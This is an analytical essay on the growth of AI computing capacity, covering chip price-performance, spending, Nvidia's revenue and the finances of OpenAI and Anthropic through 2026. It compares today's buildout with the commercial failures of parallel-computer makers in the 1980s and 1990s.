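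A dataset with such gaps can still give the right growth rate if it misses the same share of capacity each year. For China, one can check this against estimates of total 16-bit capacity from the market-research firm IDC. The Chinese machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset had 14% of IDC's total in 2020 and 20% in 2024. Capacity in the dataset grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 1.8 for IDC's total, so the uneven coverage changed the growth rate only slightly. Gaps matter more when measuring the growth of the largest machines, because finding a single large machine from 2019 or 2020 could noticeably lower that rate.

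Epoch AI's newer data on individual sites is better in this respect, because its researchers looked for the largest sites first. They estimated that the data covered 26% of global capacity by March 2026 and 44% by September, across 86 sites. They still think at least one record holder is probably missing, possibly outside the United States.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for training runs than for data centers, which are visible in satellite images. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, about a year after its release. If the largest run had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have paused, or developers may have done larger runs without publishing enough for an estimate. The trend for the most recent models therefore depends increasingly on guesses about private runs.

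Peak performance has its own weaknesses as a measure of machines. It does not account for the speed of the links between a cluster's chips, though Pilz and colleagues point out that owners can upgrade the network for about 10 to 20% of the machine's total cost. It also does not account for differences in software. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak than the H100 but was less useful for large training runs in tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

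Peak arithmetic speed is an even worse guide to how fast a machine can run finished models, because that often depends on memory speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but performs comparably on some of this work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown only 2.6-fold.

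The choice of number format affects how much performance growth comes from more chips and how much from faster chips, more than it affects the total. In Pilz and colleagues' leading machines, 16-bit performance grew 2.5 times a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6 times. Measured in each chip's fastest format, total performance still grew about 2.5 times a year, but the number of chips grew 1.5 times and performance per chip 1.8 times. One reason is that the choice of format also changes which machines rank among the ten fastest.

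## Better chips, spending and revenue behind the growth

Records of machines and training runs mostly leave out prices. If a new chip is twice as fast but twice as expensive, a buyer gets no more computation for the same money, and building a faster machine takes a larger budget. Price-performance, the peak speed per dollar of hardware, can separate the effect of better engineering from that of higher spending.

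### Dividing the growth

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.49 times as much performance each year, after inflation. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Computing power is the number of dollars multiplied by the performance each dollar buys, so spending must have grown by

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7 times a year

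On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better chips for 44%. Price-performance improved by a factor of 1.36 to 1.66 a year (90% confidence interval), which implies that spending grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 a year.

The two rates cover slightly different periods, since the first ends in 2025 and the second starts in 2024 and runs into 2026. Epoch AI also estimates how much buyers spent on each type of chip in each quarter. Adding up those estimates gives both factors for the same dates:

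| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Spending's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 16 times | 2.5 times | 75% |
| First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 52% |

During 2023, quarterly spending quadrupled from about $4 billion to $16 billion, while price-performance hardly changed. From mid-2024, price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The share of growth due to better chips rather than higher spending therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen, especially on how many new generations of chips fall between them.

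*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower estimate, before Blackwell chips had shipped in large numbers. Even 49% is less than the 60% annual improvement that Bell predicted for microprocessors in 1992. Spending on AI chips has grown unusually fast, but their performance per dollar has not.

Part of the price of a chip is profit, so stronger competition could make chips much cheaper without any technical progress. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means its products cost it about a quarter of what customers paid. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would have to pay more.

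Higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in the leading machines' performance. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of these machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and Colossus about $7 billion, which is 35 times as much for 57 times the peak performance. This comparison probably understates the improvement in performance per dollar, because public laboratories like Summit's often get large discounts. The cost estimates can also be wrong by a factor of three.

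The cost of a training run has risen even faster, because runs also last longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.5 times a year, compared with 5 times for training compute.

### How the chips became faster

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how the company's chips had become a thousand times faster at running neural networks in ten years. The K20X of 2012 did about 4 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and the H100 of 2022 does up to 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

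| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work, including matrix instructions | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |

Shorter numbers help because a multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, with a small product for every pair of digits. Multiplying numbers a quarter as long therefore takes about a sixteenth of the circuitry. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less time to move. The loss of precision matters less in neural networks than in most scientific programs.

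The second factor comes from doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before multiplying, a chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and find the numbers. By Dally's figures, this takes about 20 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiplication and addition. A matrix instruction spreads this overhead across many multiplications, reducing it to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic. The SIMD machines of the 1980s saved on control circuits in a similar way.

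Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5, or about 10% a year. The last factor, skipping zeros, requires a developer to set half of a network's weights to zero in a regular pattern. Training runs rarely use this technique, and without it the total gain is a factor of 500.

Dally's categories overlap, because smaller transistors also made room for the matrix units. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while the K20X had 7.1 billion. The H100 also uses about three times as much power as the K20X. The breakdown is still useful for judging which gains can continue. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have already moved from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, which can represent only 16 different values, so the number of bits can be halved at most once or twice more. Improving matrix instructions can add little too, because removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the energy. Smaller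 transistors can still bring gains, but slowly.

The breakdown leaves out faster memory, which affects how much of a chip's peak arithmetic speed a program can use but does not raise the peak itself. Nvidia moved the memory into stacks next to the processor, and the H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, 13 times as many as the K20X. Arithmetic speed grew far more, so programs now have to do much more arithmetic on each number they load to reach peak speed.

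Epoch AI's measure of performance multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't change the result. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold in nine years, which is again 1.49 times a year. Some of the increase per GPU comes from more silicon, since each Blackwell GPU consists of two large chips joined together.

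The gain is smaller for developers who do not use the newest number format. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, but that figure is based on its speed with 4-bit numbers. Its 16-bit peak is about 2.5 times the H100's, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it costs about 1.6 times as much. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic therefore gets about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar.

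### From public laboratories to companies

In 2019 companies owned about 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. By 2025 the companies' share had risen to about 80%. The actual increase may have been larger, because companies are more secretive about their machines. Government laboratories kept buying large computers, but their budgets grew slowly. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, was the largest public machine in March 2025 and had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

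Ownership affects what people build. Summit's owners wanted a computer for many branches of science, while the companies wanted to train and run models they could sell. Universities and government agencies can still use machines they don't own by renting capacity from cloud companies.

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. At that rate, about 80 minutes of data-center revenue equals Thinking Machines' sales for all of 1990, before adjusting for inflation.

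The filing summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) breaks this revenue down by customer. Hyperscale customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies, paid $60.1 billion. Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses paid $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The figures imply that hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%, more slowly than revenue from the second group, which includes many companies with less money of their own.

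The payments to Nvidia also give a rough idea of the cloud companies' capital spending. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data center, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If Nvidia supplied all the equipment, $60.1 billion would mean total spending of about $75 billion a quarter, or $300 billion a year. The true figure is probably higher, because Google and Amazon also install large numbers of their own chips.

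Nvidia's revenue grew faster than the 1.7 times a year estimated above. If computing power sold was still growing 2.5 times a year while spending doubled, price-performance would have improved only about 1.2 times. This estimate is rough because the revenue includes networking and other equipment as well as chips. It is consistent with most buyers still waiting that year for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which shipped late in 2026.

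### OpenAI and Anthropic

The cloud companies can pay for some of these chips from older businesses such as advertising and online retail. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income, so their accounts are a better guide to whether revenue from AI covers its costs.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Close to half of this went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). These payments exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, although they may include Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's sales.

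OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in. This cash burn is about 80% above its earlier forecast, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If revenue roughly equals the cash customers pay, OpenAI is spending about $80 billion this year, and customers cover 44% of it.

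Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, it brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it brought in more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. Tully's figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public, so they are more reliable than leaked forecasts.

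| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 50% | 45% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Future spending on computing | $856 billion (planned) | $630 billion (contracts) |

The loss figures come from the *Financial Times*, as cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The figures in the last row are not fully comparable. OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan it showed investors in July, up from $600 billion in February, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Anthropic's $630 billion is the total of seven contracts, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments.

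### How models, customers and investors drive one another

Pilz and colleagues describe the growth as a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, developers use them to train better models, and the models attract customers and more investment. In the early 2020s, products such as GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, showed companies that they could sell what these machines produced. Demand for AI chips then rose to record levels.

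A company that earns two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing can buy more computing from its own income, while one that earns less than its costs can grow only as long as investors expect it to do better later. Within about six months, Anthropic moved from earning less than its costs towards funding its own growth, which is the best evidence that this cycle can sustain itself. OpenAI forecasts a similar change, with revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027 and cash burn falling slightly to $40 billion. Customers would then cover 72% of its spending.

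The cycle also helps explain why cheaper computation has not reduced spending. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests had been falling, but the cost of running the tests had stayed flat or risen. Developers had moved to larger models that generated more text while working through each problem. As long as customers will pay for better answers, developers have a reason to use better chips to do more computation rather than to save money.

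Some of the spending may only move customers from one company to another. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a strong new model from OpenAI. If each company has to keep buying chips just to match its rivals, the industry's costs can rise faster than its revenue, even when every company is behaving sensibly.

OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that the company's quarterly results were running nearly 20% below its projections. OpenAI's spending sped up over the half-year. Two months is too short a period to show that demand has stopped growing, but extra computing evidently does not bring in extra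 revenue on schedule.

### Financing and the share fall of autumn 2026

Developers have to reserve computing long before they know how much of it they can sell. About 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. That equals more than six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's customers have made no such commitment. Fast growth would make the contracts easy to pay for, but a lasting slowdown could leave Anthropic paying for chips it does not need.

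Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. Two days after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, fell more than 4.5%, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20, at the end of a seventh straight week of losses. Nvidia had by then lost about $2.7 trillion in market value since the October peak, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026).

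Tangermann connects the wider fall with doubts that the money and debt behind AI will pay off. But Nvidia's chief executive had also resigned, and the fall on November 20 followed reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting issues at the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. Nvidia's share price is therefore a poor measure of what investors think about AI in general.

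Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can fall while sales rise. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after its record quarter. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it was preparing for more growth. Rental prices may give an earlier sign of trouble. In late 2026 The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. Rates for older chips normally fall when better ones arrive, but unsold servers suggest that supply has caught up with demand in at least part of the market.

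Some companies could still raise money after shares fell. In November Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round that it had already scaled back to $20 billion, and had extended the deadline for investors. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because no major agency has rated its credit. Investors seem to be distinguishing between Anthropic, which is close to covering its costs, and OpenAI, which is not. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes how OpenAI reported annualized revenue in October that was $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, which is another reason for caution.

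Whether revenue will cover the investment depends largely on how fast revenue grows, so even complete spending data could not settle the question. Suppose that buyers keep paying Nvidia $107.6 billion a quarter and that equipment is 80% of the cost of a data center. Total spending would then be about $135 billion a quarter, and users would eventually have to pay at least that much, plus the cost of electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a fifth of that amount. Their total leaves out other developers' revenue and the money that companies such as Google and Meta make by using AI to improve existing products, which no one reports separately. If OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate of 45% to 50% a quarter, it would reach $135 billion a quarter in about a year. At 10% a quarter it would take more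 than four years, by which time many of today's chips would be obsolete.

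## Why the earlier machines failed commercially, and whether the reasons still apply

Most makers of parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s failed. They spent money on the machines before they knew whether customers would cover the cost, as companies are doing again now. Observers blamed cheap microprocessors, the work of rewriting programs, a lack of customers, government subsidies or bad management. Several of these causes may have contributed, but they have different implications for machine learning.

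### Commodity microprocessors

A company that designs its own processor needs years to develop it and usually sells few. Ordinary microprocessors sell in the millions, and those sales pay for a better design every year or two. In conference slides, Thompson (2020) gives the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance for four periods. The last column is calculated from his rates.

| Period | Improvement per year | Time to make up a tenfold lead |
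|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% | 5.5 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 11 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 20 years |
| 2015–2018 | 4% | 59 years |

At the first of these rates, a special processor that arrived two years late had lost more than half its advantage. The custom chips of nCUBE and Kendall Square Research fell behind in this way. So did companies that had nothing to do with massive parallelism. A 1995 editorial in Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, describes how Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, left his old company in 1989 to build very fast single processors from gallium arsenide. His new company, Cray Computer, closed without selling a machine. His former colleague Stephen Chen also ran out of money, then started another company that built servers from Intel's PC chips.

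Fast, cheap microprocessors explain why custom processors lost, but not why so few companies could stay in business by connecting standard ones. Makers of parallel machines could buy the cheap chips too. Thinking Machines did so for the CM-5, and Intel made the chips itself, yet both left the business. A maker with the same chips as everyone else could compete only on its network and software, and IBM could offer those too.

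Microprocessors stopped improving so quickly because of heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

For decades, each time engineers made transistors 30% smaller in each direction, they could also lower the voltage by 30% and raise the frequency by about 40%. Capacitance, the charge a transistor needs per volt, fell by 30% as well. A transistor's switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changed by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about 0.49. Each transistor therefore used half the power and took up half the area, and a chip with twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, got no hotter. By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the factor became 0.7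 × 1.43, or about 1, so power per transistor stopped falling and the chip with twice as many transistors used twice the power.

Makers could have accepted hotter chips for a while, but the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power consumption was so high that raising frequencies further no longer made economic sense. In May 2004 Intel cancelled a single-core design to concentrate on chips with several cores. Thompson calculates that if clock speeds had kept rising as they did between 1985 and 2002, a chip in 2018 would have run at about 270 GHz. Actual chips ran at 4 GHz and had six cores.

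The slowdown may have been sharper than the table suggests. Hennessy notes in a textbook chapter that the fastest test results since 2007 come from software that automatically spreads work over several cores, so some of the apparent gain comes from using more cores rather than faster ones. The blog post *a look back at single threaded cpu performance* (2012) reports that Nvidia's Bill Dally had expected annual growth of 19% after the turning point but found that it was closer to 5%.

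A slower rival makes special chips easier to justify. Thompson's slides estimate how many chips a maker has to sell before a specialized design is worthwhile, depending on how much faster it is than an ordinary processor and how quickly ordinary processors improve per dollar:

| Initial advantage of the special chip | Sales needed at 48% a year (1994–2004) | Sales needed at 8% a year (2008–2013) |
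|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The 60 machines that nCUBE had sold by 1987 contained about 4,000 processors. Designing a chip cost far less then, so the model's thresholds are too high for nCUBE, but 4,000 is still far below them. Google received about 800,000 of its own TPUs in one quarter of 2026.

This cause of failure no longer applies to machine learning as a whole, because an ordinary processor isn't going to overtake a GPU. But GPUs are now the mass-produced chip that competitors have to beat. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% a year, almost exactly the rate at which microprocessors improved in the 1990s. At that rate, a start-up with a tenfold lead over GPUs would lose it in about six years if its own chip didn't improve.

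### Rewriting programs

Programs for one parallel machine rarely ran on another, and a customer who paid to rewrite them might find a few years later that the maker had gone out of business. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* cites an estimate by Thompson and his colleague Svenja Spanuth that moving software to a specialized processor costs $11 per line. Moving a million-line program would therefore cost $11 million, about the inflation-adjusted price of a full CM-1. The estimate comes from a later period and different hardware, but it helps explain why customers were reluctant to move their programs to parallel machines.

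Several companies that tried to spare customers from rewriting their programs also failed. Dietz describes Multiflow, whose compiler searched ordinary programs for operations that could run at the same time. He thinks the idea was right, and Intel and Hewlett-Packard later adopted parts of the compiler. But the machine did not use the newest chip technology and cost too much for its speed. Myrias, in Canada, made separate memories look like one shared memory, as Kendall Square later did. Programs ran without much change, but often far more slowly than programmers expected.

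Scientists eventually did rewrite their programs. In 1994, the year Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection, makers, laboratories and universities agreed on MPI, a standard set of commands for sending messages between processors. MPI left the programmer to decide where data should go and when to send it, so programming was about as hard as before. But a program that used MPI could run on another maker's machine, and scientists still use the standard today. This suggests that customers minded the lack of a lasting standard more than the difficulty of programming.

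Machine learning has a standard programming platform in CUDA, which Nvidia has kept compatible from one generation of GPUs to the next. Most researchers use it through libraries such as Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, or Facebook's PyTorch, released in 2016, rather than writing CUDA programs themselves. The researcher describes a network as a series of operations on matrices, and the library calls routines that specialists have already tuned for the chip. When a new chip arrives, the specialists rewrite a few dozen important routines and everyone's programs run faster. The makers of the Connection Machine had no equivalent, because a climate model and a crash simulation have much less code in common than two neural networks.

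Nvidia's competitors, however, still face the old problem of moving software to new hardware. Thompson and Spanuth observe that a program rewritten for specialized hardware tends to stay on it. Programs that depend on CUDA are expensive to move, and a rival chip needs equally good routines before its higher peak speed is useful.

### Whether anyone needed the machines

Oil companies, weapons laboratories and weather forecasters could use more computing than anyone could sell them, but there were only a few hundred such customers. The business market that makers of parallel machines were counting on stayed small. If large neural networks had been useful in 1990, they might have created the missing demand, since they can use almost any number of processors.

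The earlier machines certainly lacked the computing power to train a network like AlexNet, which took about 4.7×10^17 FLOP. IBM's GF11, which reached 3.8 billion FLOP/s in 1989, would have taken almost four years, even if the network had fitted into its memory. IBM had built only one GF11. Carnegie Mellon's much cheaper Warp would have taken about 200 years. Researchers also usually have to train a network many times before they find good settings.

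Training data was also lacking. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers at other universities had gathered from the web and paid thousands of people online to label. Nobody could have done that in 1990. At the resolution AlexNet used, the photographs take up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, 60 times as much as the census data that a MasPar customer processed around 1992 in what was then an impressive demonstration.

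The evidence on whether machine learning needed new methods as well as faster chips is mixed. Cireşan and colleagues recognized handwritten digits with little more than decades-old methods and a faster chip. AlexNet needed more new ideas. Its units responded more simply to their inputs, which made training several times faster, and it randomly switched off units during training to avoid memorizing the pictures. Large language models needed both the 2017 transformer design and the large amount of text on the web.

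Neural networks could not have rescued Thinking Machines under any management. Some small networks were useful, in speech recognition for example, but companies could soon run those on ordinary computers. The important change since 2012 is that each larger network has been worth more than the last, so buyers of bigger machines immediately have work for them. If that stopped being true, builders of AI data centers would have too little work for their machines, as the earlier makers' customers did, and would have spent much more money.

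### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not accept them until about 2012. She calls this period the "lost decades" and attributes the delay to ordinary processors, which are bad at multiplying matrices because they fetch data through a narrow connection to memory. GPUs, which were developed for games, happened to be good at it.

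Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in Lisp or Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks this helped rule-based AI stay popular.

Some of her evidence is weak. She lists the Ring Array Processor among machines designed for logic programming, but its builders made it to train neural networks for speech recognition. GF11 ran back-propagation at more than half its peak speed. So some machines of 1990 suited neural networks very well, but they were rare and still too slow. Thompson's rates imply that single processors became about 1,000 times faster between 1990 and 2010, if the 52% annual rate also holds for 1990 to 1994. A GPU was about 2 to 15 times faster than a well-programmed CPU. Most of the wait was therefore for faster chips in general, and GPUs shortened it by perhaps 3 to 13 years at the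 rate CPUs were then improving.

Rule-based AI is also an awkward case for Hooker's argument. Programming languages, the first Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation project were all designed around it, but it still lost. Hooker can answer that a breakthrough needs several things to go right, including the hardware. That makes her argument more plausible but harder to test, and she admits it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

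Her warning about the present has better support. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to produce, and the investment pays off only if the use it was designed for lasts more than three years. Designers therefore optimize for models that are already popular. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images that tries to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps are not large matrix multiplications. Testing whether they work at scale costs much more than testing another conventional network.

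Later writers have accepted the idea of a hardware lottery but questioned how harmful it is. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the lottery also speeds up progress, because it concentrates effort on methods that people can try immediately, as happened after AlexNet. But it shares Hooker's worry that chips built for transformers may hold back alternatives, such as models that produce a whole text by gradually refining it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also influence hardware, because they can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives makers a reason to produce them. Nvidia's addition of matrix units in 2017 fits this view, but neural networks were already an important market by then, so the example is less encouraging for an idea that has no users yet.

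Boing Boing's *The bubbles in VR, cryptocurrency and machine learning* takes the argument furthest. It suggests that once processors stopped getting faster and only became cheaper, programmers began to prefer problems that many processors can share, and investors followed them into a "parallel computing bubble". The first half of this reasonably describes what happened after 2004. Calling machine learning a bubble has become harder to defend now that customers pay Anthropic about twice what it spends on computing, though OpenAI's accounts look much worse.

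### Subsidies and management

In 1996 Bell called Thinking Machines a "state computer company" and argued that subsidies had made such firms less able to compete in an open market. He wanted the government to fund prototypes at universities, leave companies to develop them, and let government-funded users buy whatever they preferred. The timing supports his argument, since Thinking Machines grew while DARPA was arranging its sales and began losing money soon after the arrangement ended. Its first machine also lacked Fortran and floating-point hardware, and a company that depended on ordinary scientific customers would hardly have risked leaving them out.

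But public money had worked well for IBM. In the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Agency jointly sponsored an IBM supercomputer called Stretch. According to a National Academies history, people said that having to satisfy two such different customers with one machine was an important reason for the success of IBM's later System/360, which became the standard business computer. This account suggests that the danger is in relying on a single sponsor with unusual preferences, as Thinking Machines did.

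Subsidies also don't explain which companies survived. GAO concluded that DARPA's placement of machines was "unjustifiably biased" towards Intel and Thinking Machines. nCUBE, MasPar and Kendall Square got none of those placements, and by the end of 1996 all five had gone bankrupt, stopped making parallel machines or moved to other markets. The comparison is imperfect because DARPA's favouritism took customers away from the other three companies, but having to do without its help didn't make them successful.

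The evidence of poor management includes Thinking Machines' expensive lease and Kendall Square's false accounts. Dietz also recalls that Kendall Square put on a puppet show at a supercomputing exhibition where visitors wanted technical details. Multiflow handed out buttons that made fun of vector computers, although most of the scientists it hoped to sell to loved those machines. Any of this could have lost a company some sales.

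Supercomputing was a small market with high development costs, and the makers of massively parallel machines entered it just as microprocessors were making it smaller. Bad management probably affected which companies failed first, but it cannot explain why most companies in the industry failed. Afuah and Utterback list 14 entries into the conventional supercomputer business between 1955 and 1989, counting IBM twice. Seven had ended by 1990, and the companies of Cray and Chen soon followed. Some of these nine were divisions of large firms, such as Texas Instruments, that gave up an unprofitable line. Most entrants left, even though the list covers four decades and many styles of management.

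### AI-chip companies as a second test

Since about 2014, investors have funded dozens of startups that design chips for neural networks. Demand for neural network computing was growing fast, and most of the startups' money was private. If many of them failed anyway, such failures can be explained without weak demand or government subsidy.

Many recent makers of AI chips have also failed commercially. Intel bought Nervana in 2016, reportedly for about $400 million, and dropped its chips in 2020 after buying a second AI-chip company, Habana Labs. Wave Computing went bankrupt in 2020 and re-emerged as MIPS, a designer of conventional processors that it had bought in 2018. Graphcore raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Its revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. All three companies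 competed with GPUs that improved every two years and had far better software, which suggests that they were hurt by the same two causes as the makers of custom processors around 1990.

**Groq** designed a chip that keeps a model's parameters in fast on-chip memory, so it can produce text with little delay. In December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed the technology and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff were moving to Nvidia. *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) gives the reported value of the deal as about $20 billion. Nvidia presented a system built on the design in March 2026 and had it in full production by August (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

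What remained of Groq raised $650 million to run other people's models in its 13 data centers. In August it joined Nvidia's partner program for cloud companies, according to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026). It now plans to install Nvidia's version of its own design. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that some of Groq's former engineers are suing the board, which they accuse of keeping billions from other shareholders. The design was good enough for Nvidia to pay a great deal for it, which would have delighted most of Thinking Machines' investors, but Groq did not become an independent supplier of chips.

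Cerebras is the best example of a start-up that has survived. It makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips, so data moves between chips less often. In the second quarter of 2026 it raised $6.4 billion in what it calls the largest share offering ever by a semiconductor company (Cerebras, 2026). It has contracts with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, and one with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion.

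Cerebras's sales are still small. Its third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million, about a five-hundredth of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the company was still making a loss and had $26 billion of orders waiting, much of it from OpenAI. At the third quarter's pace, delivering those orders would take about 31 years, so Cerebras has to grow very fast. It also depends on one customer, OpenAI, which is spending far more than it earns. Kendall Square had similar customers, who could pay only if their own funding arrived.

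Cerebras has found a way around the software problem, though, by selling more of its computing as a cloud service. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) shows that Cerebras's hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million in a year, while revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million. Cloud customers send questions to a model and get answers without needing to know what chip produced them, so only Cerebras's own engineers have to program the machine. Groq also moved from selling chips to selling the use of them.

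Google's TPU shows how much easier it is for special hardware to succeed when the company that designs it is also the customer. Google knew what programs the chip would run, wrote the library that ran on it, and could pay for several generations from its advertising business. Its own work was enough to justify large production runs without outside buyers. The TPU is therefore strong evidence against the old rule that special hardware always loses to mass-produced chips, but weaker evidence that a new company could do the same, since very few have data centers to fill. In the 1980s nobody had them, except perhaps the government, which bought its machines from others.

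### The two periods side by side

A small market and fast-improving rivals best explain why the earlier machines failed. These problems no longer threaten parallel computing as a whole, but they still threaten most companies that try to sell a new kind of chip.

| | About 1983 to 1996 | Since about 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Many different scientific programs, often hard to divide among processors | Mainly matrix multiplication for neural networks, which have so far improved with size |
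| Customers | Government laboratories, universities and a few industries such as oil | Cloud companies and AI developers, who serve businesses and the public |
| Software | Separate programs for each maker's machine, with no common message standard until 1994 | CUDA and shared libraries, which make new Nvidia chips easy to adopt and rival chips harder |
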